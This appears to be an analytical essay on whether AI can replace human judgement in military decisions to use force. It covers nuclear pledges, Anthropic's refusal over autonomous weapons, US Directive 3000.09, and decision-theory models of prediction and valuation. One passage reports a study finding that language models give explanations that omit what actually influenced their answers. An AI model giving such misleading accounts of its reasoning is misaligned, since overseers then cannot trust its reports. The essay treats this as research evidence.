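# The argument that AI lacks the judgement, emotion and experience needed for decisions to use force

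## Where AI enters decisions to use force

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, plan operations and recommend targets. The Pentagon used it for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran, as Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in 2026. Many political scientists and military officers argue that a machine cannot replace a human decision-maker in a military crisis, because it lacks the judgement, emotion and experience that people bring to the decision. Governments have made pledges consistent with this view, mostly about nuclear weapons, and some AI companies restrict how armed forces may use their models.

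A decision to use force is any choice to attack, from a soldier firing on a truck to a president ordering a nuclear strike. A good reason for keeping AI out of the president's decision may not justify keeping it out of the soldier's.

### Four levels of decision, two roles for a machine

The smallest decision is whether to fire on a particular target, as when a drone has a vehicle in view and a person or machine must decide whether to release the weapon. At the next level, a headquarters lists the buildings or people that its forces will attack. Israel's target-recommending systems in Gaza are the best-known case of AI doing part of that work. Above that is the resort to force, a state's decision to begin an armed conflict, as when a cabinet debates whether to strike an army massing on its border. Nuclear launch is a separate level. Herbert Lin explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear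 Weapons* (2025) that no leader presses a button that lights the engines. The leader gives an order, and a chain of people passes it down to the launch crews and is supposed to stop any order that lacks proper authority.

International humanitarian law governs how states fight, and the United Nations Charter governs whether they may start. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) criticise scholars and diplomats for focusing almost entirely on how states fight. Their example is the US-led Political Declaration on military AI, which 51 countries had signed by November 2023 and which treats military AI as a matter of weapons systems. Scholars and diplomats have mostly overlooked programs that advise a cabinet on whether to go to war, because these are not weapons.

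At any of these levels, a machine can have one of two roles. In decision support, it gives assessments, options or recommendations to a person who decides. A program might read satellite images and intercepted messages and warn a president that a neighbour will probably attack within the week, but the president would still decide how to respond. Similar programs exist; Erskine and Miller, for example, cite reports that contractors working with US special forces tested a tool for predicting Taliban attacks.

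Delegation means that the machine makes and carries out a decision without a person approving that particular decision. An example would be a cyber-defence system that strikes back at an attacker's network by itself. Erskine and Miller point out that such a response could amount to starting a war.

Soldiers and diplomats usually talk about "the loop" instead. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* explains the terms. A person is in the loop if the weapon cannot attack until that person has selected and authorised the target. A person on the loop can stop an attack, but the weapon does not need permission to start one. On the definition above, a weapon with a person only on the loop already involves delegation.

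### What counts as AI

The word "AI" covers three kinds of program in this debate. The oldest kind follows rules that people wrote, such as sounding an alarm if a radar track exceeds a certain speed on a certain bearing. An engineer can, in principle, follow such a program from input to output and see why the alarm went off. A classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples, such as radar tracks of missiles and of airliners. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels, and the program can then label new tracks. Everything it has learned is stored in those numbers, and Lin stresses that people generally cannot read them back as reasons. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and its developer then trains it further to behave as intended. It can write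 an assessment of a crisis, list the options and argue for one of them.

An objection to one kind of AI system may not apply to another. A system that follows written rules can't handle a situation that the rules' writers didn't foresee, whereas a language model will produce an answer about any situation that someone can describe to it, so the concern is whether the answer is any good. Erskine and Miller hold that language models only appear to deliberate and exercise judgement, because they work by statistical inference about which symbol comes next. That claim is about what happens inside the model, and it doesn't settle how the model's advice would compare with a general's.

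### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the argument against machine decision-makers runs like this:

1. Good decisions to use force depend on some human contribution, such as judgement, fear of the consequences or experience of earlier crises.
2. Machines lack that contribution.
3. Nothing else that machines have, and nothing that designers can add, does the same job.
4. So machines cannot be substitutes for human decision-makers.

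In November 1979, a training tape got into an operational computer of the US nuclear command system and set off a false alarm. Lin argues that an AI system combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have taken the tape for a real attack, since a realistic training tape contains exactly the data that a real attack would produce. Recognising the mistake required somebody who could look beyond that data.

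That is good evidence that people contribute something a machine connected only to the sensors lacks. It is weaker evidence that only people could supply it. Engineers could give the machine a log of which tapes are running, or have it check with the radar stations, but they would have to think of this beforehand. Defenders of human judgement will answer that the next false alarm will have a cause nobody thought of, and much of the dispute is about how widely that answer applies.

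Lin also thinks that wisdom, compassion and mercy have a part in nuclear decisions, and that people who feel no real fear of nuclear war are probably the wrong people to make them. He writes that it is uncertain whether only humans can have these traits in the long term, though he sees little progress towards machines that do.

The claim that good decisions depend on a human contribution requires evidence that emotion or experience improves decisions on balance. Showing only that they affect decisions isn't enough, because people also bring anger, exhaustion and wishful thinking into a crisis. Even if the argument holds, it only rules out machines as substitutes for people. A machine could still complement people by making their contribution more useful, as a good map does for a good navigator.

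Three different conclusions go under the name of this argument, and writers often slide between them.

One argument is that machines cannot decide as well as people. Researchers can test this claim about performance, at least in simulations, by giving people and machines the same crisis and comparing what they do.

Another objection is that nobcan rely on machines to decide well. A machine can make fewer errors than people on average and still be unreliable. Suppose an officer misreads one alarm in a hundred and a machine misreads one in a thousand. A commander might still refuse to hand over the decision if the machine's errors follow no pattern that anyone can anticipate and every copy of the machine will make the same error on the same day.

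The last conclusion is that machines should not decide even if they would decide better. The concern is who answers for the killing. Erskine and Miller fear that leaders who see a machine as an agent in its own right will excuse themselves from moral responsibility. Russia took a related position in a December 2024 comment to the United Nations, which treated the human decision-maker as responsible for a decision to use force. No test result bears on this conclusion. It also doesn't follow from the four steps, which are about what machines lack. It needs the separate premise that only a person who can answer for a decision to kill may make it.

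### The governments' pledges

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two exceptions are Israel and North Korea. The wording of the statements varies a good deal, as the Arms Control Association's collection of them shows.

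| State | When | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | June 2022 | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever the use of AI |
| France | August 2022, jointly with the US and UK | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| United States | October 2022, reaffirmed May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use |
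| China | November 2024, jointly with the US | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| India | February 2026 | Decisions on nuclear weapons will remain under human control |
| Russia | 2026, report to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty conference | Human involvement and judgement have a decisive role in the nuclear field |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution of December 2024 | Support for the principle of meaningful human control, which it urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse |

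The word "informing" extends the American, British and French promise to the warning and analysis that come before a decision, while China's covers only the decision. China made its promise at a meeting in Lima, where Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

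Two years later, after a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would extend the earlier promise well beyond nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put it in a written statement after the talks ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). Official US positions still treat nuclear and conventional force differently, affirming human "control" over nuclear decisions but speaking of human "judgement" over conventional force, as SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, notes.

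These states probably gave up little, because the pledges forbid something that hardly anyone wanted to do. Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer make the launch decision. He also describes a fully automated chain that would technically satisfy the pledges. It starts with satellite and radar data and ends with a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader. A human makes the decision, but with only the information the machine has supplied, and people tend to defer to computers.

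The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* proposes a minimum standard that would close some of this gap. Leaders should know when an assessment came from AI, be able to challenge its assumptions, and have the authority and time to disregard it. The nuclear powers have not agreed on anything this specific. The Arms Control Association finds that the major ones share no definitions and are not holding talks on how to put the principle into practice. In the UN General Assembly, 118 states voted for a resolution on AI in nuclear command and nine voted against it. Six of those nine have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. ORF, an Indian think tank, reads the vote as a split over nuclear weapons themselves, so it may be weak evidence of how much these governments want automation.

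Governments also give few reasons for these pledges. The pledges are decent evidence that governments want a person to make the final choice, but they aren't evidence of whether a machine would choose worse.

### Anthropic's refusal

In early 2026 the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, insisted that its AI suppliers accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human in the loop. On 26 February its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that today's most advanced systems are "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons, and that using them would put American troops and civilians at risk. He added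 that without proper oversight the weapons cannot be relied on to exercise the critical judgement that professional troops show every day, and that the guardrails they need do not yet exist.

Amodei's conclusion is about reliability and is limited to present systems, though his mention of judgement makes it sound like the political scientists' argument. He called the partially autonomous weapons now in use in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy. He allowed that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical too, and he says the department did not accept his offer to work with it on making them more reliable. He would not have made that offer if he thought that machines must never decide to kill. The next day Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) gave reliability as the only reason for the weapons exception. Amodei also told CBS News that he worried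 about who would oversee a large army of drones with no human soldiers deciding whom to shoot, which better engineering alone would not resolve.

Anthropic did not object to decision support. According to Amodei, the department already used Claude extensively for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and he wrote that military decisions belong to the department, not to private companies. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary, nevertheless accused him of wanting to control the US military personally, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). On that account, the dispute was more about who sets the limits than about what machines can do.

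OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within days. In a statement, it named any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons as a red line (OpenAI, 2026). Under the narrower contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the system will not "independently direct" such weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This limit depends on what the rules require, whereas Anthropic had based its own on what the models can safely do.

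MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reported in October 2026 that the department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and had since stopped using its products. A federal court in California ruled for the company in August. An appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation in September, two to one, and Anthropic has challenged that ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

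## What "judgement" means

The claim that machines lack judgement can be true in one sense of the word and false in another. Writers who make it may mean the ability to apply a general rule to a particular case, to grasp a whole situation at a glance, to care whether one's picture of the world is true, or to answer for a choice. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), by the economist Goldfarb and the political scientist Lindsay, uses the word in another sense, to mean placing a value on each possible outcome of a decision.

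### Applying a rule to a case

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls the ability to work out what to do in a particular case practical wisdom. Someone who knows that light meat is healthy, but not which meats are light, won't make anyone healthy, he says. Someone who knows only that chicken is healthy will do better. Similarly, a soldier who is permitted to fire on anyone showing hostile intent can know the rule and still not know whether a man walking towards his checkpoint with one hand inside his coat is showing that intent.

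Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that no further rule can close this gap. Suppose the army adds a rule that hostile intent means moving quickly towards soldiers after a warning. The soldier now has to decide what counts as quickly, and whether the man heard the warning. Any rule for deciding that will contain terms that also need applying, and so on without end. At some point a person must apply a rule without another rule for how to apply it. Kant called this ability judgement, and thought people could practise it but not teach it. A doctor, a judge or a statesman might know every rule of his profession and still apply them wrongly to a particular case.

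The regress is a good argument against a program made only of explicit rules. Such a program ends the regress at some threshold, say a walking speed of two metres per second, but only because an engineer picked that number. It will treat a deaf man hurrying home the same way it treats an attacker. The engineer can add an exception for deaf people, but it won't cover a child who runs past after a ball.

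Classifiers and language models learn from examples, without anyone writing a definition of hostile intent into them. A trained network then sorts a new case without consulting any rule about hostile intent. The computer it runs on does follow explicit rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers. A soldier's brain cells likewise obey the laws of chemistry, but it doesn't follow that he is applying a rule about hostile intent. If the regress showed that a trained network cannot apply concepts, it would show the same about people. Kant himself gave examples a role in learning judgement. He called them its go-cart, meaning the wheeled frame in which toddlers learned to walk.

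Testing can show how well a network applies a concept. A machine would have this ability if it sorted unfamiliar cases about as well as experienced officers and military lawyers do when they have time to look at the evidence. The test has to allow for disagreement among the experts. If two lawyers agree on 85 cases in a hundred, it makes no sense to require a machine to agree with either of them on 99.

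Language models can at least take such a test, since someone can describe any case to them in words. The main worry is that a network will do well on most cases but fail on one that any person would find easy. Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed a similar failure in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel it.

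### Seeing the whole situation

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used the French term *coup d'oeil* ("glance") for a commander's ability to see quickly what matters in a confused situation, when most people would miss it or find it only after long study. Goldfarb and Lindsay open their paper with a passage from his *On War* (1832) that includes the remark "talent and genius operate outside the rules".

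Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, described something similar in politicians. In *Political Judgement*, a 1957 talk, he argued that a statesman such as Bismarck takes in shifting, overlapping details, too many and too fleeting to label one by one, and sees how they fit together. Berlin didn't consider this ability mysterious, but he thought it was closer to a novelist's skill than to a scientist's, and he doubted that any science of politics could replace it.

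Oddly enough, his description fits a neural network quite well. A network weighs thousands of faint, overlapping features at once, and its designers can't label them all either. AlphaGo, the program from Google DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, included a network that looked at a position and estimated who would win, without playing the game out. Go players had long put that kind of assessment down to intuition. (Herbert Simon and Hubert Dreyfus disagreed about whether human intuition is itself a form of trained pattern recognition.)

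But in Go, everything that matters is visible on the board, whereas in a crisis Berlin's statesman also has to work out which facts are relevant. A machine starts with whatever data somebody connected to it. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that military data may stop being relevant when the mission or the surroundings change, and that it takes a person to notice when and why. They were writing in 2020, mostly about systems built for a single prediction task. A present-day language model, asked what is missing from an intelligence file, will often produce a sensible list, and it can search for the missing information if it has access to other sources. Their argument is therefore weaker when applied to these models than to the systems they had in mind.

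To show this ability, a machine would have to take the reports available partway through a crisis, including the irrelevant and misleading ones, and pick out the few facts that later turned out to matter. Famous crises make a poor test because a language model's training data includes accounts of how they ended.

The evidence that people have the ability is also weaker than it looks. Berlin's models of good judgement are mostly statesmen who succeeded, and historians write fewer admiring books about leaders who were equally confident but lost. It is also hard to tell afterwards whether a successful leader saw the situation clearly or guessed right.

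### Caring whether it is true

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes reckoning from judgement. Reckoning is calculation, which computers do very well, and he includes the pattern recognition of neural networks in it. Judgement is deliberation by somebody who is committed to the world the calculation is about. A person with judgement knows the difference between the world and a description of it, and gives up the description when the two conflict. Smith adopts the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that the trouble with computers is that they don't give a damn, and he thinks that AI systems so far only reckon.

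A strike early in the 2026 war with Iran illustrates his worry. US forces hit a girls' school that their data had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and the strike killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A system that only reckons can get from the label to the coordinates without a calculation error, but somebody needed to question whether the label was still true.

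However, neither outlet reports that AI chose the target, and the Pentagon says that commanders remain in charge of every decision. If so, people also failed to ask the question. The case is good evidence that checking matters, but it gives little reason to think that people can be relied on to do it.

Part of what Smith asks for is observable. A machine could compare the label with a recent photograph, report that its sources conflict, and drop a category that doesn't fit. Language models with access to other sources can already do some of this. Smith also asks for caring, and no test of behaviour will settle whether a machine cares. Probably the best reason to think caring matters, even if a machine does the checking, is that a list of checks covers only the errors somebody thought of, while a person who would be horrified to bomb a school keeps looking for mistakes. Researchers could test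 that claim, because it is about performance in unforeseen cases.

### Imitation and competence

Erskine and Miller credit language models with even less than Smith does. In their view, the models only appear to deliberate, do not understand what they are conveying and cannot reflect critically on themselves. They also object to saying that a model makes mistakes or "hallucinates", because a model that produces a false sentence is doing what its designers built it to do, which is to produce probable text. They argue that the models always make things up, and that the result sometimes happens to correspond with reality.

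Erskine and Miller's complaint relies too heavily on the words "happens to". A model can't answer thousands of new questions correctly by luck, so training must have given it something that tracks the facts. Besides training models to predict text, developers reward answers that pass a check, such as code that runs or a correct mathematical solution. No such check exists for advice on whether to strike a neighbouring state, so the complaint is stronger for that kind of advice than for mathematics.

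A more general reply is in the spirit of Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to ask what a machine can do in open-ended conversation instead of whether it thinks. An actor who plays a surgeon can say the lines but can't remove an appendix. If he could remove appendixes from patients who weren't in the script, and could cope when one of them started to bleed, it would be strange to call his skill an imitation. In the same way, a machine whose imitation of deliberation works across new cases is competent at deciding. Its inner workings then matter only as evidence of whether the imitation will keep working.

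This seems right as far as competence goes. But it offers no way to establish that the imitation will hold up in a war, when real crises are so few. It also doesn't address Erskine and Miller's practical fear that leaders will mistake fluent text for careful thought and defer to it even more readily than people already defer to computers. A competent machine may still be unable to answer for its decisions.

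### Answering for the choice

When a general makes a judgement call that goes wrong, other people can demand her reasons, and a court martial can punish her. Judgement in this sense depends on her being answerable to other people as well as on her skill.

In *Can Institutions Have Responsibilities?* (2003) and other work on moral responsibility in world politics, Toni Erskine argues that states and some other organisations can be moral agents, because they can deliberate and act on the result. On this view, a machine isn't ruled out just because it isn't human. Erskine excludes present AI systems because they lack the capacities that responsibility requires.

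Her position thus depends partly on the claim that machines only imitate deliberation. If a later system really did deliberate, it might meet her criteria. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) sets a different requirement, that whoever makes the decision can be punished. If a weapon chooses its own targets, he argues, it is unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for a choice that neither could predict or control, and nobody can meaningfully punish the weapon, so nobody is responsible. One response is that the commander is responsible for releasing a weapon he couldn't predict, much as the owner of a dangerous dog is responsible for letting it out. This works well if he knew the danger, but less well if his superiors had told him that the weapon was safe.

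To be answerable, a machine would have to give the reasons that actually produced its choice, and people would need to be able to impose a sanction it had cause to care about. Language models give reasons when asked, but *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin and colleagues, found that these reasons can leave out what influenced the answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, and their explanations did not mention the pattern. People also rationalise their choices, but a court can still imprison them for what they did.

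### Decisions that computers should not make

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that some decisions, such as a judge's or a psychiatrist's, should stay with people however capable computers became. He conceded that a computer might sometimes reach the correct decision, but said it would do so on grounds that no human being should accept, because it has not lived a human life. He had been dismayed at how readily people confided in ELIZA, a simple program he wrote in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. He also complained that in Vietnam, officers who had no idea how their computers worked had in effect let them choose which hamlets to bomb.

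John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, had once asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer. He reviewed Weizenbaum's book under the title *An Unreasonable Book* (1976) and found its moralising vague.

McCarthy had a point, because the book contains two arguments. Weizenbaum also wrote that, since nobody now knows how to make computers wise, nobody should now give them tasks that demand wisdom. That argument would no longer apply if computers became wise. The unconditional argument, that computers should not be given such tasks however capable they become, needs a reason why it matters who decides even when the decision is right. There is a plausible reason in a courtroom, where a defendant may be owed a hearing by somebody who could have stood in his place. It is harder to find a reason that applies to a family living next to a military target, who would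 presumably prefer whichever decision-maker is less likely to kill them.

The US government made an argument of this kind in a 2018 white paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). It held that automated identification and engagement of targets can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. If that is correct, following Weizenbaum's rule would lead to more deaths, and its defenders have to say how many they would accept. If it is wrong, that is already a good reason to keep machines out of these decisions, and the rule is unnecessary.

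### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US military policy also uses the word. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012, requires weapons with autonomous functions to be designed so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary of the revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system" but has no entry for human judgement or for appropriate levels of it. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity.

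The vagueness is deliberate. The United States argued in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term, because the right amount of judgement differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. This makes some sense, since the crew of a ship under attack by thirty missiles may only have time to decide whether to switch on the defences, while a headquarters planning to bomb a building may have days.

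In a paper on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that, on the official reading, human judgement means a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon. The weapon can then operate autonomously, without a human in the loop to control each shot. A Defense Department official nevertheless told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when forces use autonomous capabilities. That claim is hard to reconcile with the directive, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and sets out how officials may approve one.

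Most of the directive is about the conditions for judgement. Engineers must test the weapon against realistic opponents, operators must be able to understand its controls, and the services must certify that the operators have been trained. For many autonomous weapons, three senior officials must verify before development, and again before fielding, that people will be able to exercise appropriate judgement. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't set a standard for how good the judgement must be. A commander who activates the weapon after only a glance at a map has still exercised human judgement. He may well have broken his duty to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, but that law also applies to soldiers using ordinary weapons.

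The directive uses "judgement" mainly to mean a person's place in the decision. The United States (2018) told other governments that the key issue is whether machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the flexible standard rests on the rule that human beings keep full responsibility for lethal decisions. Judgement in this sense means being answerable for the decision. A mediocre officer would therefore meet the requirement, but a machine on its own would not, even if it applied the law of war better than any officer.

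Even a clear definition would miss part of the problem, because the directive covers weapons but not the software that prepares decisions. An article in E-International Relations (2022) compares a military decision to a dish, whose flavour depends on what went in long before the meal. US Army and Marine planners list in advance the moments when a commander will have to choose, with the options for each. If software reports that such a moment has arrived, it has shaped the choice before the commander exercises any judgement.

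In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, but does not mention human judgement. In its targeting doctrine, revised in April, the Pentagon expects a shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", NDTV reports.

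Some senators want to put the older phrase into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require appropriate levels of human judgement and "ultimate human responsibility", according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. As part of this, it would require ways to supervise and stop a weapon and records of how it selected its targets. It would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. According to NOTUS, the bill still does not specify what human judgement would look like.

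Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, parts of which went into the committee's draft, does define the responsibility. Commanders or operators must be able to understand the context in which the weapon operates, supervise or stop it, and ensure it complies with the law. But the bill requires the means of supervising and stopping a weapon only "when appropriate given system design", so a weapon designed to work out of radio contact might not need them.

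## Prediction by machines, valuation by people

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that better and cheaper AI will make people more important in war. They expect machines to take over the work of finding out what is going on and people to keep the work of judgement, by which they mean valuing the outcomes. A program could therefore recognise missiles better than any officer and still have no judgement in this sense.

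### The four parts of a decision

On this account, a decision needs data, prediction, judgement and action. Suppose a warship's radar picks up a fast object (data). A program estimates a 90% chance that it is a missile and not an airliner (prediction). Someone has judged how bad it would be to shoot down an airliner and how bad it would be to lose the ship (judgement). The ship then fires or holds fire (action). Prediction here means filling in missing information, which needn't be about the future, so translating an intercepted message also counts.

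Machine learning has made prediction easier, which increases demand for the judgement that goes with it, just as a fall in the price of bread increases demand for butter. If an air force's analysts used to flag a hundred suspicious vehicles a day and its software now flags ten thousand, the air force has far more decisions to make about which are worth attacking.

Goldfarb and Lindsay find support in military history. Engines and guns took over much of the action, then satellites and sensors took over much of the data collection, and each time people shifted to other tasks. Guided bombs let smaller forces hit more precisely, but headquarters then needed more people to decide what to hit. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to push such decisions down to junior soldiers, who will have to weigh local politics and repair the software when new situations arise.

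This is decent evidence about earlier machines, all of which left judgement to people. If a machine took over judgement as well, there might be no work left for people to do. In an interview with Georgia Tech, Lindsay himself asked when judgement would be automated and whether parts of it cannot be.

### Where machines should do well

How useful AI is for a military task depends on how much relevant data exists and how clearly people can state what they want. Goldfarb and Lindsay give an example of each combination of these two factors in a table.

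| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgement** | Machines have the advantage: logistics and administration | Automation is risky: targeting error |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together: intelligence and planning | People have the advantage: strategy and command |

Automation is probably most dangerous when the goal is clear but the data are poor. Commanders are tempted to automate "destroy enemy tanks" because the goal is clear, but the program may have been trained on few pictures of tanks under this enemy's camouflage, and it may mistake a bus for a tank and fire on it.

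The resort to force and nuclear launch belong at the bottom right. The data there are poor for reasons that better algorithms won't remove. Brenner (2026) lists several of these reasons in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, including corrupted data, secrecy rules that keep agencies from sharing information, and adversaries who use AI to plant false signals. He concludes that AI will improve short-term political forecasting but cannot be relied on for judgement.

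But people also judge worse when data is sparse. The table ranks people above machines at strategy and command, which could be true even if people were terrible at both. Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves point to a large literature in political psychology on how badly leaders judge.

### When a perfect forecast is worth nothing

The economics behind this argument comes from a formal model in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018). A decision-maker chooses between a safe action, which always has the same payoff, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on the situation. Unusually, she doesn't know what the risky action would be worth in each situation until she has spent time thinking about it.

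In a military version, a patrol commander sees a convoy that is equally likely to belong to smugglers or to a militia. Letting it pass is worth 6 in either case. Stopping it is worth 10 if stopping that group is right, and 0 if it isn't. She hasn't yet thought about whether stopping either group is right, and she gives even odds for each.

With no further help, stopping the convoy is worth 5 on average and letting it pass is worth 6, so she lets it pass. If a perfect sensor identifies the convoy as the militia, she still doesn't know whether stopping a militia is a good idea. Stopping is therefore still worth 5 on average, and she still lets the convoy pass, so the perfect prediction is worth nothing.

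Suppose instead that she thinks both cases through but has no sensor. She will stop the convoy only if stopping is right for both groups. The chance of that is one in four, so she gets 7 on average. With both the sensor and the thinking she gets 8. The sensor therefore adds 1 if she has thought about what she wants and nothing if she hasn't. In general, if the risky action is worth R when it is right, the safe one is worth S, and v is the chance that the risky action is right in a given situation, judgement alone yields v²R + (1 − v²)S. Judgement with prediction yields vR + (1 − v)S, which is larger because v is larger than v².

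These sums leave out the time spent thinking, which reduces the payoff in the model. If the delay reduces it by more than a quarter, thinking isn't worthwhile even with the sensor, and she should let the convoy pass. If she can think almost instantly, getting even quicker makes the sensor slightly less valuable, because she has time to work through both cases without knowing which is real. So prediction and judgement raise each other's value only over a middle range of thinking speeds. A president with ten minutes to respond to a missile warning may well be outside that range.

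The model can't show that machines lack judgement, because Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people have it. Its treatment of complex situations also fits poorly with the table. When a situation is too complex for anyone to predict anything useful, the best choice is a default that works well on average, which a machine can follow. Agrawal and colleagues therefore write that the most complex tasks "may be more, not less, amenable to automation". People are most useful in situations that are too rare to have a settled rule but predictable enough to be worth thinking about.

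Goldfarb and Lindsay could reply that a leader in a crisis can do more than choose between two actions. He can telephone the other side, send a reconnaissance aircraft or think of an option nobody has listed. That seems right, but thinking of a new option is a different skill from valuing the existing ones.

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) have since distinguished "opportunity judgment", which is spotting a chance to start or improve something, from "payoff judgment", which is knowing what to do in a given situation. In their model, better tools always make opportunity judgment more valuable, but not always payoff judgment, because people with a good tool put in less effort of their own. If an analyst stops checking the images that the software flags, and the two together become less accurate than she was alone, then knowing what to do with an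 accurate answer is worth less than before. The claim that better prediction tools make valuation more important thus depends on people keeping up their own effort.

### A missile warning

To explain why decisions require payoffs, Agrawal and colleagues use the example of a bank that is unsure whether a card payment is fraudulent. The bank needs to know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief. A government that receives a missile warning has the same problem, with higher stakes.

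Suppose the chance of an attack at any one check of the sensor is 1 in 100,000. The sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of checks when there is no attack. In ten million checks there would be 100 attacks. The sensor would catch 99 of them and give 99,999 false alarms. The chance that an alert signals a real attack is therefore 99 in 100,098, or about 0.1%.

Whether to launch also depends on the added loss from waiting if the attack is real (L) and the loss from launching if it isn't (W). If p is the chance that the attack is real, launching is worthwhile only if pL is greater than (1 − p)W. When p is about 0.1%, L must be more than about 1,000 times W.

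Launching doesn't stop the warheads already on their way, so L covers only the extra damage from waiting, such as missiles destroyed in their silos or the loss of all means of giving orders. W is the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake. It is hard to see how L could be even as large as W, let alone a thousand times larger, so the government should wait. No sensor can measure the ratio of L to W, because it depends on what people care about.

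With a single sensor, however, the ratio hardly matters in practice, because almost everyone's values lead to the same answer. The ratio matters more as prediction improves. Suppose several such sensors, whose errors are independent, all give the alert.

| Sensors giving the alert | Chance that the attack is real | Launching is worthwhile only if |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1% | L is more than about 1,000 times W |
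| Two | 9% | L is more than about 10 times W |
| Three | 91% | L is more than about a tenth of W |

With three sensors, reasonable people could disagree about whether to launch. A leader who thinks retaliation after an attack would be pointless slaughter will wait, while one who thinks losing the deterrent would mean losing the country might launch. I think this is the best case for Goldfarb and Lindsay's claim, because better prediction has turned a question about sensors into one about values.

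The independence of the sensors matters a great deal, though. A training tape set off the alarm in 1979, and adding more sensors would not have prevented it if their data had passed through the same computer.

The starting figure of 1 in 100,000 matters just as much. If officials put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100 during a severe crisis, a single alert raises it to 50%, and L need only exceed W. No country has suffered an attack by nuclear missiles, so neither a person nor a machine has the data to work out the right starting figure.

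Deciding that an alarm is false, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, is prediction in the economists' sense. The best-known case of a person preventing a nuclear war therefore belongs to the part of the decision that Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to take over where data allow. They can answer that the data in 1983 were not good enough for a machine to make that prediction. But then the human contribution was good prediction from poor data, which their argument about payoffs doesn't explain.

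### Fixing the payoffs in advance

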